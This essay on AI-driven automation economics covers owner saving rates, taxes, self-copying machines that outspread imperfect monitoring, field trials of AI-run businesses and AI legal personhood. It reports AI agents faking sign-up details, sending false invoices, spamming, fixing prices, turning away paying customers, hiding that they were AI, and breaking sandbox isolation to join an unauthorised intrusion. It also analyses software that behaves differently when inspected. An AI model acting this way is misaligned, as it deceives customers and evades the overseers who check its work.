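Automation also needs finance. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when it could pay for itself. Workers' savings now fund some new machines, so automation could run short of money if it destroys wages too quickly. *Automation breakaway* is the point at which savings from capital and "artificial labour" alone cover the cost of further automation. Artificial labour does the work of employees, but investors can own it and buy more of it, as they can with machines.

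Suppose further automation costs 30 a year. Owners of capital save 20, owners of artificial labour save 5 and workers save 6. The total of 31 covers the cost, but only with the workers' savings included. A few years later, owners of artificial labour save 15. With the 20 from owners of capital, this makes 35, so automation could continue even if workers saved nothing. Edhan and Hellman find that automation can bring breakaway closer even when it slightly reduces total output, as long as it moves enough income from workers to owners who save more.

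Breakaway means the money is available, but somebody must still decide to spend it on machines. In Edhan and Hellman's model, an investor decides how much to rely on workers' savings, and a sensible investor starts relying on them less while they are still useful. The investor could also decide to stop building machines and enjoy the income.

The example of the two firms with their machines and power leaves out this decision. If people own the firms, they have to choose every year to take no profits out. A few might do so for decades, out of ambition or a desire for power, or because a fund reinvests their dividends automatically. It is harder to believe that nearly all owners and their heirs would do so forever, since most people save so they can spend later. This is a better objection to a decoupled economy than the claim that firms would run out of customers.

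It is weaker if AI systems own the firms. An AI system instructed to expand Marlow needs no further reason to order another machine, and it has no family that wants to spend the money on other things. But somebody has to create such a system, give it capital or let it keep what it earns, and then fail to take the money back. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes have modelled whether competition would favour machines that divert production towards making more machines. The growth models show only that a lack of human customers wouldn't stop AI owners if they existed and could get the resources they needed.

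## Does competition shrink the human share, and how fast?

An AI-owned firm that reinvests all its profits would build wealth faster than a family that lives on part of its profits. Economists have studied this kind of competition between patient and impatient families since the 1920s.

Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined families that live forever and differ in how heavily they discount the future. A family with a discount rate of 3% values a pleasure next year about 3% less than the same pleasure now. If savings earn more than 3%, the family saves and gets richer. If savings earn less, it spends its capital and then borrows until it can only just stay alive after paying the interest. Ramsey concluded that society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant an income so high that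 more would not make the family happier.

*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Robert Becker, 1980) derives a stricter version of this result. In the economy it models, the most patient family ends up with all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages. Suppose three families have discount rates of 2%, 3% and 5%, and capital earns 6%. At first they all save. As capital accumulates, each new machine adds less than the last, so the return falls. Below 5%, the least patient family starts to sell its capital, and below 3%, the second family does too. The return settles at 2%, with the first family owning all the capital. Even a family with a discount rate of 2.1% would end up with none.

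The families in this result never die, never become more or less patient, and care about their descendants as much as themselves. Ramsey also looked at people who save only for their own old age and leave nothing behind. In that case no group takes over permanently, because patient people spend their savings before they die and their children start again from nothing. The most impatient borrow when young and are on average in debt. Everyone starts adult life with no capital and needs wages to save or repay debt, so if AI did all the work, they would have neither capital nor wages to start from. An AI-owned firm fits the assumptions of the first result better than any family does, since it need not retire and has no heirs who might squander its wealth.

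Becker's result also depends on the return falling. Hayashi notes that if the return stays constant, families divide into those whose wealth grows without limit and those whose wealth shrinks towards nothing. With a constant 10% return, all three families in the example would get richer for ever, and the most patient family's wealth would grow fastest. A constant return is closer to an economy in which machines build more machines without running short of anything. Owners in that economy can lose nearly all their share of total wealth without losing any money, even if the most patient investors end up with almost everything, as Trammell and Patel expect.

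### Ninety-five per cent against ninety-nine

The speed of the decline depends on how much owners consume. If everyone earns the same return and reinvests a fixed part of it, an owner's wealth grows in proportion to the owner's saving rate. When the whole economy has grown *G*-fold:

new share = old share × *G*^(own saving rate ÷ average saving rate − 1)

Paul Christiano used a calculation of this kind to respond to Critch, who had argued that firms that aim only to acquire more resources would beat firms that cared about people. Christiano agreed, but thought it would take an extremely long time. He wrote that if the average owner saves 99% and you save 95%, your share will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

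The formula gives a smaller loss. Its exponent is 95/99 − 1, or about −0.04, and 10,000 raised to that power is about 0.69, so the share falls by about 31%.

Christiano didn't say how he got his figure, but a different meaning of "saving rate" gives a similar one. Suppose that each round, some owners keep 95% of everything they have, capital as well as income, while others keep 99%. The share held by those who keep 95% is multiplied by 95/99 each round. If the economy doubles each round, it grows 10,000-fold in about 13 rounds, and their share falls by 42%. If it grows by 73% a round, that takes about 17 rounds, and their share falls by half.

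Differences in how much owners consume matter more when growth is slow. If the economy grows by 10% a round, it takes 97 rounds to grow 10,000-fold. Over that time, an owner who consumes 5% of their wealth each round, when the average is 1%, keeps about 2% of their original share. Christiano's example is reassuring if consumption is a small part of income, or if growth is very fast.

Most people save far less than 95% of their income. In listing advantages that Critch might have in mind, Christiano put the world's present saving rate at 25% and supposed that power-seeking firms would save close to 100%. The table applies the formula to an economy that grows 10,000-fold while the average owner saves nearly all their income.

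| Owner's saving rate | What remains of the owner's share | Growth in the owner's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63% | 6,310-fold |
| 75% | 10% | 1,000-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10-fold |
| 0% | 0.01% | none |

An owner who saves 25% keeps a thousandth of the original share but is ten times richer, and can consume ten times as much.

An economy takes about 312 years to grow 10,000-fold at 3% a year, and 35 years at 30%. The share falls fastest in the early years, and an owner who saves 25% has lost half of it by the time the economy has grown 2.5-fold.

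But if people own nearly everything and consume most of their income, the average owner can't be saving nearly everything. A more realistic example starts with a few AI-owned firms that hold 1% of all wealth and reinvest everything they earn, while people own the other 99% and reinvest a quarter of their income. If both earn 10% a year, the firms' wealth grows by 10% a year and people's by 2.5%, so the firms catch up after about 65 years. By then, people are five times as rich as they were at the start. If the firms started with 0.01%, they would need about 130 years. Making their initial stake a hundred times smaller only doubles the time, so a government that wanted to preserve the human share would do better to narrow the gap in growth rates than to keep the first AI-owned firms small.

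### A cost of living that doesn't grow

Fixed saving rates may be the wrong way to think about survival, because a family with a thousand times its present income wouldn't need a thousand times as much food. Christiano argued more broadly that keeping people safe and comfortable would soon cost very little compared with total output.

Suppose an owner has wealth *W*, earns a return *r*, and consumes a fixed amount *c* every year. The owner's wealth then changes each year by:

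*r* × *W* − *c*

The owner's capital grows only if *W* is more than *c*/*r*. If *W* equals *c*/*r*, the owner lives on the return and the capital stays the same. If *W* is less, the owner must sell some capital every year, which lowers the next year's income, until none is left.

With a return of 10% a year and consumption of 2 a year, the threshold is 20. If an owner starts with 100, the return on 20 covers consumption indefinitely and the other 80 grows untouched. After thirty years the owner has about 1,416, and a rival who started with 100 and consumed nothing has about 1,745. The owner's wealth then settles at 80% of the rival's. A fifth of the original share is therefore enough to fund the owner's consumption for life, and the same consumption by each later generation of heirs.

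An owner who starts with 15 earns 1.5 in the first year and spends 2. The shortfall of 0.5 grows each year, and the money runs out in about 14 years. Two families with the same tastes and the same return can therefore end up far apart, with one extremely rich because it started above 20 and the other destitute because it started below. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, so patience would not help them without wages or transfers.

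The threshold also rises if living gets more expensive. If the same basket of goods costs 5% more each year, the threshold becomes *c*/(*r* − 5%), or 40, and the owner who starts with 100 ends up with 60% of what the rival has. If the cost of living rises as fast as the return on capital, no fortune is big enough to last. Competition over saving can't by itself push a moderately wealthy owner into poverty, but it could if it also drove up the price of land or energy.

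### Taxes and lower returns

Christiano also pointed out that taxes usually move much more from high savers to low savers than was taken from high savers in his example. Even a modest tax changes the long-run result.

Suppose people own 1 unit of capital, AI-owned firms own 11, and all capital earns 10% a year. A government takes 2% of the firms' wealth each year and gives it to people, who still save only a quarter of their income. The firms earn 1.1, pay 0.22 in tax and reinvest 0.88, so their wealth grows by 8%. People earn 0.1 from their own capital and get 0.22 from the government. They save a quarter of this 0.32, or 0.08, so their wealth also grows by 8%. The human share stays at a twelfth for as long as the tax lasts. With a 5% tax, it would settle at a third.

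The payment must grow with the firms' wealth. If the government froze it at 0.22, people's share would start falling towards zero again. Growiec and colleagues likewise say that a basic income must rise in line with total capital income to keep inequality in check. They expect capital owners to lobby for it to rise more slowly.

Progressive taxes can also undo Becker's result among people. Sarte (1997), in *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium*, showed that patient and impatient owners can coexist if richer ones pay higher rates. If capital earns 6%, a tax of two thirds leaves a very rich and patient owner with 2%, while a tax of one third leaves a less patient owner with 4%. Each may then have just enough reason to keep their wealth. Saez found that the best progressive tax on capital income brings every large fortune down to a finite size. Bouché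 and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model an economy that people keep joining with no wealth. They find that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can also each allow less patient people to keep some wealth.

Differences in returns can reduce people's share of the economy more than differences in saving. Suppose people and AI-owned firms both reinvest everything, but people earn 8% a year when the average return is 10%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, people's share has fallen by 84%, compared with 31% in Christiano's example. People can't prevent this by saving more, because they already reinvest everything they earn.

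*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which some households persistently earn higher returns than others. Households' returns typically differ from the average by about five percentage points, and half of a household's advantage remains after about eight years. In the simulation, wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, whereas an income tax that paid for a basic income barely changed it.

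A wealth tax on residents fails, however, when the owners are abroad. Wossnig also simulates a country that pays foreign companies to use their AI. When these payments are about an eighth of output, foreigners gradually acquire around 70% of the country's capital, or almost all of it if the payments rise with automation. Wossnig finds that the country can still tax the payments before they leave. If the foreign companies belonged to AI systems, people everywhere would be in the position of this country's residents. Taxing the payments would be harder if AI-owned firms could move the work to wherever taxes were lowest.

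### Machines that make too many machines

In these calculations, a firm pays out 2 when an owner who wants to consume 2 tells it to. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies firms whose machines may not follow such orders exactly. In its model, people always own every firm and all the electricity, so nobody's legal share of wealth falls.

In the model, a machine is a unit of hardware with software on it. Each period it turns electricity into output and then wears out. The software determines how to split the output between new machines and goods for people, and it copies itself onto every new machine. Firms choose only how much electricity each machine gets, and the total supply of electricity is fixed.

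Suppose a machine produces 1.5 units with the usual amount of electricity. Under the software that serves people best, it makes one replacement machine and 0.5 units of consumer goods. A copying error then produces software under which it makes 1.1 machines and 0.4 units of consumer goods. The loss is hardly noticeable, but each new machine also makes 1.1 machines, so after fifty generations one faulty machine has about 117 descendants.

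If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can stop this. Buyers pay nothing for a faulty machine, so a firm that runs one can sell only its 0.4 of consumer goods, which doesn't cover an electricity bill of 0.5. The firm cuts the machine's power, and the faulty software dies out. But Ely and Szentes show that transparency isn't enough by itself, because faulty machines would still spread if buyers could tell the machines apart but paid the same for all of them.

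If buyers can't tell faulty machines from the others, every machine sells at the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. The faulty machines multiply, and then machines with software that makes even more copies displace them. As more machines share the same supply of electricity, each produces less. The process stops when a machine has only enough power to produce its own replacement. Consumption is then zero, as are the prices of electricity and machines. People still nominally own everything but can't use any of it, so the human share of wealth is zero.

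*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes this as a failure of the price system. The first welfare theorem requires a market for every good, and there can't be separate markets for two machines that buyers can't tell apart.

### Why good monitoring isn't enough

Ely and Szentes find that almost perfect monitoring leads to the same outcome as no monitoring. In this version of the model, buyers see how many machines a firm has produced, with some random error. They can scrap anything whose reading is too high to come from normal software.

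Suppose errors are never larger than 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards that limit. A normal machine produces one copy, so its reading never exceeds 1.1. A faulty one sometimes goes over, and buyers then destroy all its copies. With these invented numbers:

| Copies the software makes | Chance that buyers notice | Average copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.9188 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.0050 |
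| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

The worst software dies out, but the other two kinds spread. When the fault is ten times smaller, the software makes a tenth as many extra copies, but buyers are only a hundredth as likely to notice. A small enough fault therefore always spreads, and more accurate monitoring only reduces how large that fault can be. The efficient economy is unstable unless monitoring is perfect, and the only stable outcome is one where people consume nothing.

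Critch argued that small shortfalls compound but didn't give a mechanism, and this provides one. It also answers Christiano's question about how firms could stop serving their human owners. Machines that supply slightly fewer consumer goods still take over, even though the owners want those goods and the market rewards firms that supply them.

The theorem does not specify how long this takes, and it could take a very long time. In the example, the software that makes 1.01 copies needs about 140 generations to double its numbers relative to normal machines. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the fastest-spreading fault would need about 14,000 generations. A generation might last a week for software and ten years for a factory. For factories, 14,000 generations would take 140,000 years, which leaves plenty of time to improve the monitoring.

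The result also depends on how errors become rarer near their limit. If an error of 0.1 were as common as an error of zero, software that made 1.01 copies would have a 5% chance of going over the limit, and only 0.96 copies would survive on average. Buyers could then stop it from spreading by scrapping every suspicious machine. Errors that become rarer gradually are probably more realistic, but "any opacity at all" overstates what dooms people.

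### What the owners could do

Ely and Szentes assume that people can't modify the software, so a fault passes to every later copy. A real firm could wipe each new machine and install the original program from a protected master copy. Faults would then last one generation, and there would be no inherited differences for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich have this kind of control in mind when they compare AI development to breeding.

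It works less well if nobody has a clean original. Ely and Szentes regard self-copying as a simplified picture of AI systems helping to build others. AI companies already use models to train their successors, so a bias could pass on through the training data without anyone copying a faulty file. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) reports on a *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* paper arguing that we are entering an era of AI systems that can evolve.

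Owners in the model also judge each machine by a single noisy reading. A firm that recorded which machines came from which could average the readings across a family of related machines. In the example with errors of up to 0.1, a family of about 70 would usually be enough to reveal software that makes 1.01 copies. This is ordinary quality control, and it would catch much smaller faults in larger families.

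An even simpler defence is for people to withhold electricity. Ely and Szentes let people keep control of the electricity supply, which they call a best case, but in their model each firm reacts only to prices and electricity has no use outside the factories. By the end, people are giving all their electricity away to machines that make nothing for them. Real owners could use it to heat their homes. Even if inspectors couldn't find any faulty machines, a government could see consumption falling across the economy and ration electricity to factories until they replaced their software. Nobody in the model can do this, because it has no government and no firm large enough to affect the market.

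These defences would be weaker against software that behaved differently during an inspection. The machines in the model follow one fixed rule and don't react to prices or to being watched. Ely and Szentes chose the rule for simplicity and argue that more complex software would only have more ways to spread. A machine that made exactly one copy when someone was counting and 1.1 otherwise would pass every test that averages readings. Owners could then detect the extra copies only by comparing the number of machines that exist with the number firms had reported, which is easier for factory robots than for copies of a program.

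## How close are firms to running without people?

Ely and Szentes start with machines that already run production and copy themselves. Today's AI-run firms are much less advanced. In the most recent test, which ended in December 2026, three of the best AI models started 15 real businesses, and all 15 lost money.

### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

The test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Andon Labs, the startup behind the San Francisco shop Andon Market, let each model start five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. The models had to find something to sell that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours. They could advertise but not write to strangers. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, email and web hosting. After 77 hours the results were:

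| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses exclude the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it hardly traded. It calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, and it turned away customers who wanted to pay. Andon Labs thought Astra was acting more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

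Fable's results are more informative about how close the models are. It mostly sold funeral programmes and the energy reports that builders need for permits, but it spent too much on advertising. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, its total loss would then have been about $70 instead of $1,013. Andon Labs concluded that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. That seems fair, though five businesses per model over three days is limited evidence.

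The businesses were supposed to run without human help, but Astra filed 21 requests for it. Neon did some tasks itself that the other models passed to a person, and twice it made up a date of birth to get through a sign-up form. Fable refused to make one up. Companies write sign-up forms for people, so an AI running a business alone has to enter false details, ask a person for help or abandon the sign-up.

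### False invoices and long naps

Three months earlier, a company called Bottleneck Labs had given seven models $300 each and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible. The company's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the models earned nothing in 72 hours. Email providers blocked one model for sending too many emails, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Another spammed about 780 job seekers whose addresses it had collected from an online forum. Almost all of the models chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

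The seven models spent about $360 on real purchases and $2,800 on their own computing. Many human founders also sell nothing in their first three days, but they rarely send invoices to strangers. An earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, began with a phone app that already had 61 users. After a day the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the experiment had lost $447, only about $100 of it from the business's own funds.

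### A café with no stove and 120 eggs

Andon Labs has run two businesses for much longer. Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona started with $21,000 and by mid-May had spent more than $16,000, partly on setting up, and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. In November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

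People make and serve the coffee, and Mona does the office work. It did some tasks well, such as arranging the electricity, advertising for staff and getting a permit for outdoor tables, but it was much worse at ordering. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and when the staff pointed this out it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Willison (2026), quoting Andon Labs' account, adds that it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona no longer takes it into account.

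Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, has had similar trouble. It chooses the stock, sets the prices and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and needed a reminder. A month later, a visiting journalist found the shop without customers and losing money fast (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). Luna told Sherwood News that a board of advisers at Andon Labs helps it with some things.

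### Better at simulated customers

AI models do far better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and cope with late deliveries and refund demands. GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515 over five runs. The record has been rising by about $822 a month, measured by model release dates.

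In the simulation, customers arrive on their own, in numbers that depend on the season, the weather and the price. A later version of the same model sold nothing when it had to find its own customers. The simulated customers also don't try to talk the model into giving things away, whereas real customers did in Project Vend, an experiment that Anthropic and Andon Labs began in 2025.

In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money in the first phase, about a month long, partly because staff could talk it into discounts. Andon Labs then made a second agent, Seymour Cash, its chief executive and set targets such as selling 100 items a week. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that Claudius then gave away less and eventually made a profit, though perhaps only because customers got tired of asking for deals. A similar AI-run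 shop at The Wall Street Journal did much worse. Journalists persuaded it to give away a PlayStation, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents made every business decision and, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), could pay the company's staff to restock the shelves. AI agents were thus already doing the work of human managers, though on a very small scale and with unusually forgiving customers.

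### Agents that trade with each other

In a decoupled economy, AI-run firms would deal mostly with one another. Anthropic tested a small market of this kind in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the goods. In parallel trials, employees represented by a weaker model got worse deals but generally didn't notice.

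The agents negotiated alone, but they traded goods that people wanted to sell and other people took home, so final demand was still human. What happened to the employees with weaker agents is more worrying for the ownership argument. If people can't tell that their agent got a poor price for a used bicycle, Marlow's teachers may also struggle to tell whether its AI manager is getting a good price for batteries.

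In another version of the vending test, several agents run machines at the same location and may trade or cooperate, using simulated money. Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 cooperated against customers by forming price-fixing cartels in most of its runs, according to Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator. Widespread cartels like these would undermine the competition that the first welfare theorem assumes.

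### Large firms that people still direct

AI does far more useful work in large companies where people choose the projects. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. According to an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

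Forty-five times as much code may not be forty-five times as useful, since some of it may be work nobody would have paid an engineer to write. The 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Neither figure covers sales, contracts, hiring or the choice of what to build, so a firm could score high on both and still have human managers deciding every project.

But the rise from under 1% to 26% took six months. Even if the ratings are off by a factor of two, the share of research that people lead at this company is shrinking quickly.

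### Why copies might beat a company of people

Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with Trammell, argued in 2025 that people focus too much on how clever a single AI system might be and too little on what many copies could do together. Suppose Marlow's best plant manager has spent ten years learning why batteries fail in humid weather. If Marlow opens a second plant, it must hire someone who will take years to learn the same things. A copy of an AI manager would know them on the first day, so Marlow could open twenty plants with its best manager running each.

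Copies of an AI manager could also share their memories. If the copy running one plant discovers that a supplier is cheating, the copies running the other nineteen plants could know within seconds. Checking on workers would be cheaper too. If 1,000 workers each write a daily report that takes five minutes to read, one day's reports take 83 hours to read, so no human chief executive can read them all. An AI chief executive could read every report, order and complaint for the cost of the computing power.

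Patel supplies a mechanism that the competition argument otherwise lacks. A successful human company can't reproduce itself, because its skills and habits are in the heads of its staff. As a result, badly run firms survive for decades next to well-run ones. An AI-run firm could copy a whole department that worked well. Good methods and mistakes would then both spread as fast as the firm could pay for computing power. If the manager misjudges humidity, all twenty plants will make bad batteries in the same week.

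AI agents currently cooperate badly. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites benchmark tests in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information in handovers or checked results poorly. Adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to message each other. They spread false beliefs about how the test would grade them, and 700 joined an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

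### What still needs a person

Some jobs stay with people because somebody has to be responsible for the result. In InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), an academic at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning at the café managed by Mona, an AI. A court can't fine or imprison Mona. Insurers, landlords and banks can't hold it liable either, so they will probably want a person or a solvent company to sign their contracts.

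Job applicants' trust in an AI employer depends partly on what it discloses. Luna was slow to tell applicants that it was an AI, according to AllMind's *An AI started and employed an entire store with $100,000*. Applicants who find out late have good reason to wonder what else the employer hasn't told them.

The café and the shop still need people for physical work, but those workers don't have to be managers. Someone must also accept legal liability, though one person could sign for a hundred firms. The bigger obstacle to replacing human managers, for now, is AI's unreliable judgment. If a person has to check every order for eggs, the firm saves little on management.

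### When firms vanish all at once

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model how people might lose their jobs as AI improves. They distinguish competence, which is how well a worker does tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers function together. In a large firm people can specialise, but they also spend more time in meetings and misunderstand each other more. In the paper's main example:

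best firm size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

Most of the people in the example have a coordination score of 0.75, so firms work best with six of them. At a score of 0.96, the best size is about 43, and at 1 or above, a bigger firm is always more productive. Greater competence raises everybody's output but doesn't change the best size.

Teams of people can beat an AI system that is better than any one of them. For example, a coder might score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. The weaker skill limits the product, so either person alone has an overall competence of only 1.8, while a balanced team of coders and writers has 5. An AI system that scored 3 at both skills would beat either person alone but would lose to the team if it coordinated no better than they do.

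From there, people can lose their jobs in two ways. In the gradual case, people and AI copies work in the same firm, and the AI system coordinates well throughout. As its task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3, the firm reduces its human specialists from about 4.6 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to none, replacing them with AI.

In the sudden case, firms staffed only by people compete with firms staffed only by AI. The AI system's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves. An AI copy costs 1 to run, and a person won't work for less than 1. Each specialist in a balanced team of six produces about 13.8 units. By the paper's formula, an AI copy produces about 12.2 units when its coordination is 0.80, and all twelve specialists in the economy have jobs. At 0.86 it produces about 14.1 units, so AI-only firms can undercut human-only firms even if the specialists accept pay of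 1, and every human-only firm closes. Employment drops from twelve to zero at a coordination score of about 0.85.

Employment figures would give no warning of this, but falling pay would give some, because competition from AI firms pushes pay down to the minimum before the jobs go. Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. Firms in a real industry differ, so they would not all reach the threshold together.

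The sudden case matters for the competition argument because nobody in the human firms has to agree to automate. In Critch's story, managers install the software themselves. In the sudden case, Marlow's board could refuse to replace any of its managers, and they would still lose their jobs when a rival without any managers sold batteries for less. The model leaves out who owns the rival, so we can't use it to tell whether the profits would still reach people.

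### Forecasts with dates on them

Few people have predicted when firms might operate with almost no workers or managers. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted with 70% to 80% confidence that the first billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear in 2026. Payroll records and a valuation at the end of the year would show whether he was right, provided that everyone agreed beforehand on how to count contractors, since a company with one employee and forty freelancers would technically qualify. Such a company would still have a human boss, so its success wouldn't be evidence that firms can run without managers, only that they can run with almost no workers.

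*The Autofac Era* predicts companies with one to three people. One could also check this prediction against payrolls, but the essay doesn't define success precisely enough for readers to know what result would refute it.

Forecasters who answered a more precise question gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those assuming that this happens by 2100, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, answered 2047. AI falling short in a single occupation would delay the date. But a firm can do without most of its staff before AI beats top lawyers and architects, so nearly workerless firms could arrive well before 2047. The panel also answered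 in April and May 2026, before some of that year's fastest progress.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will matter more than AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. The business experiments fit this well, because nobody can test in advance whether customers in Stockholm will want canned tomatoes in their sandwiches, as a programmer can test whether code works.

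Their argument applies best to existing companies, which have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and overcome objections before they can benefit from AI. A new AI-only battery maker would have no staff to retrain, but it would still need carmakers to trust its batteries in a crash, insurers to cover the factory and a regulator to approve it. Each of those decisions could take longer than building the firm.

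## Can an AI system legally own a firm?

An AI system can't own a firm today, because no major legal system treats one as a person. In law, a person is anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A battery maker with no staff would still need a legal person as its owner, to hold title to the factory, sign for the loan and answer lawsuits.

AI systems already do things that have legal consequences. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes agents that negotiate licences or copy protected data for a startup.

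### Why a company can own a factory

Legislatures made companies legal persons because it was useful, even though companies aren't human beings. Suppose a family founds a company called Marlow, and Marlow buys a factory. Marlow owns the factory, and the family doesn't. If Marlow goes bankrupt, its bank can take the factory but not the family's house, a protection called limited liability. The family's own creditors can take its shares in Marlow if the family goes bankrupt, but they can't take Marlow's machines. Lawyers call this separation between the company's assets and the family's asset partitioning. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a grant of asset partitioning and limited liability, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

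Neither of them requires a mind, so the fact that AI systems may not be conscious isn't a decisive objection. Zucca asks instead who pays when an AI entity causes harm. Such entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many, each with very little money. Suppose Marlow's batteries cause $10 million of fire damage. If Marlow holds $10 million, it can pay the victims in full. If Marlow has split into 100 companies with $100,000 each, the one that sold the faulty batch can pay only 1% of the damage. If all 100 run on the same AI model, one defect could also affect them all at once.

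*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could escape accountability and keep their corporate rights by cloning themselves. The tactic is not new, since a New York taxi owner used ten companies with two cabs each in the 1960s, but AI would make it faster.

### Four bans and a Delaware draft

Several US states have passed laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026, according to LegiPlex's *Tennessee House Bill HB0849*. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March by 94 votes to 2.

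Even under these laws, an AI system can still act through a company such as Marlow. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly goes further. It would deny AI systems personhood and bar them from serving as company officers or directors. As quoted in the LessWrong post *Ohio House Bill 469*, it would also stop them from holding title to any property and assign whatever they earn to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. Those could be three different people, and the quoted clause sets no order of priority among them.

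Officials in Delaware, where more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home, want to allow more. In a July commentary in Fortune (2026), the Secretary of State and the chief executive of Norm Ai proposed the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which would have an AI agent as its legal manager. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the Secretary of State would run the scheme and that Norm Ai is building it. In October the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee demanded documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the AIC bill by 19 November.

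An AI would run an AIC but could not own it. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) requires each AIC to have exactly one owner, called a member, which must be a human being or an ordinary Delaware company, partnership or trust. The member has the right to the profits, can read any of the AIC's records, and must add money if the AIC runs short. An AIC with no member dissolves, and no private agreement can change that.

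The draft still has two gaps. A member can close the AIC at any time but could perhaps sign this power away, because it isn't on the list of things an operating agreement can't change. The draft bars one AIC from being the member of another, but this covers only direct ownership, so an AIC might own an ordinary company that owned a second AIC. A state committee would have to approve each AIC, though, and officials could shut one down immediately. The law would expire after three years unless legislators extended it.

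### A company with nobody in it

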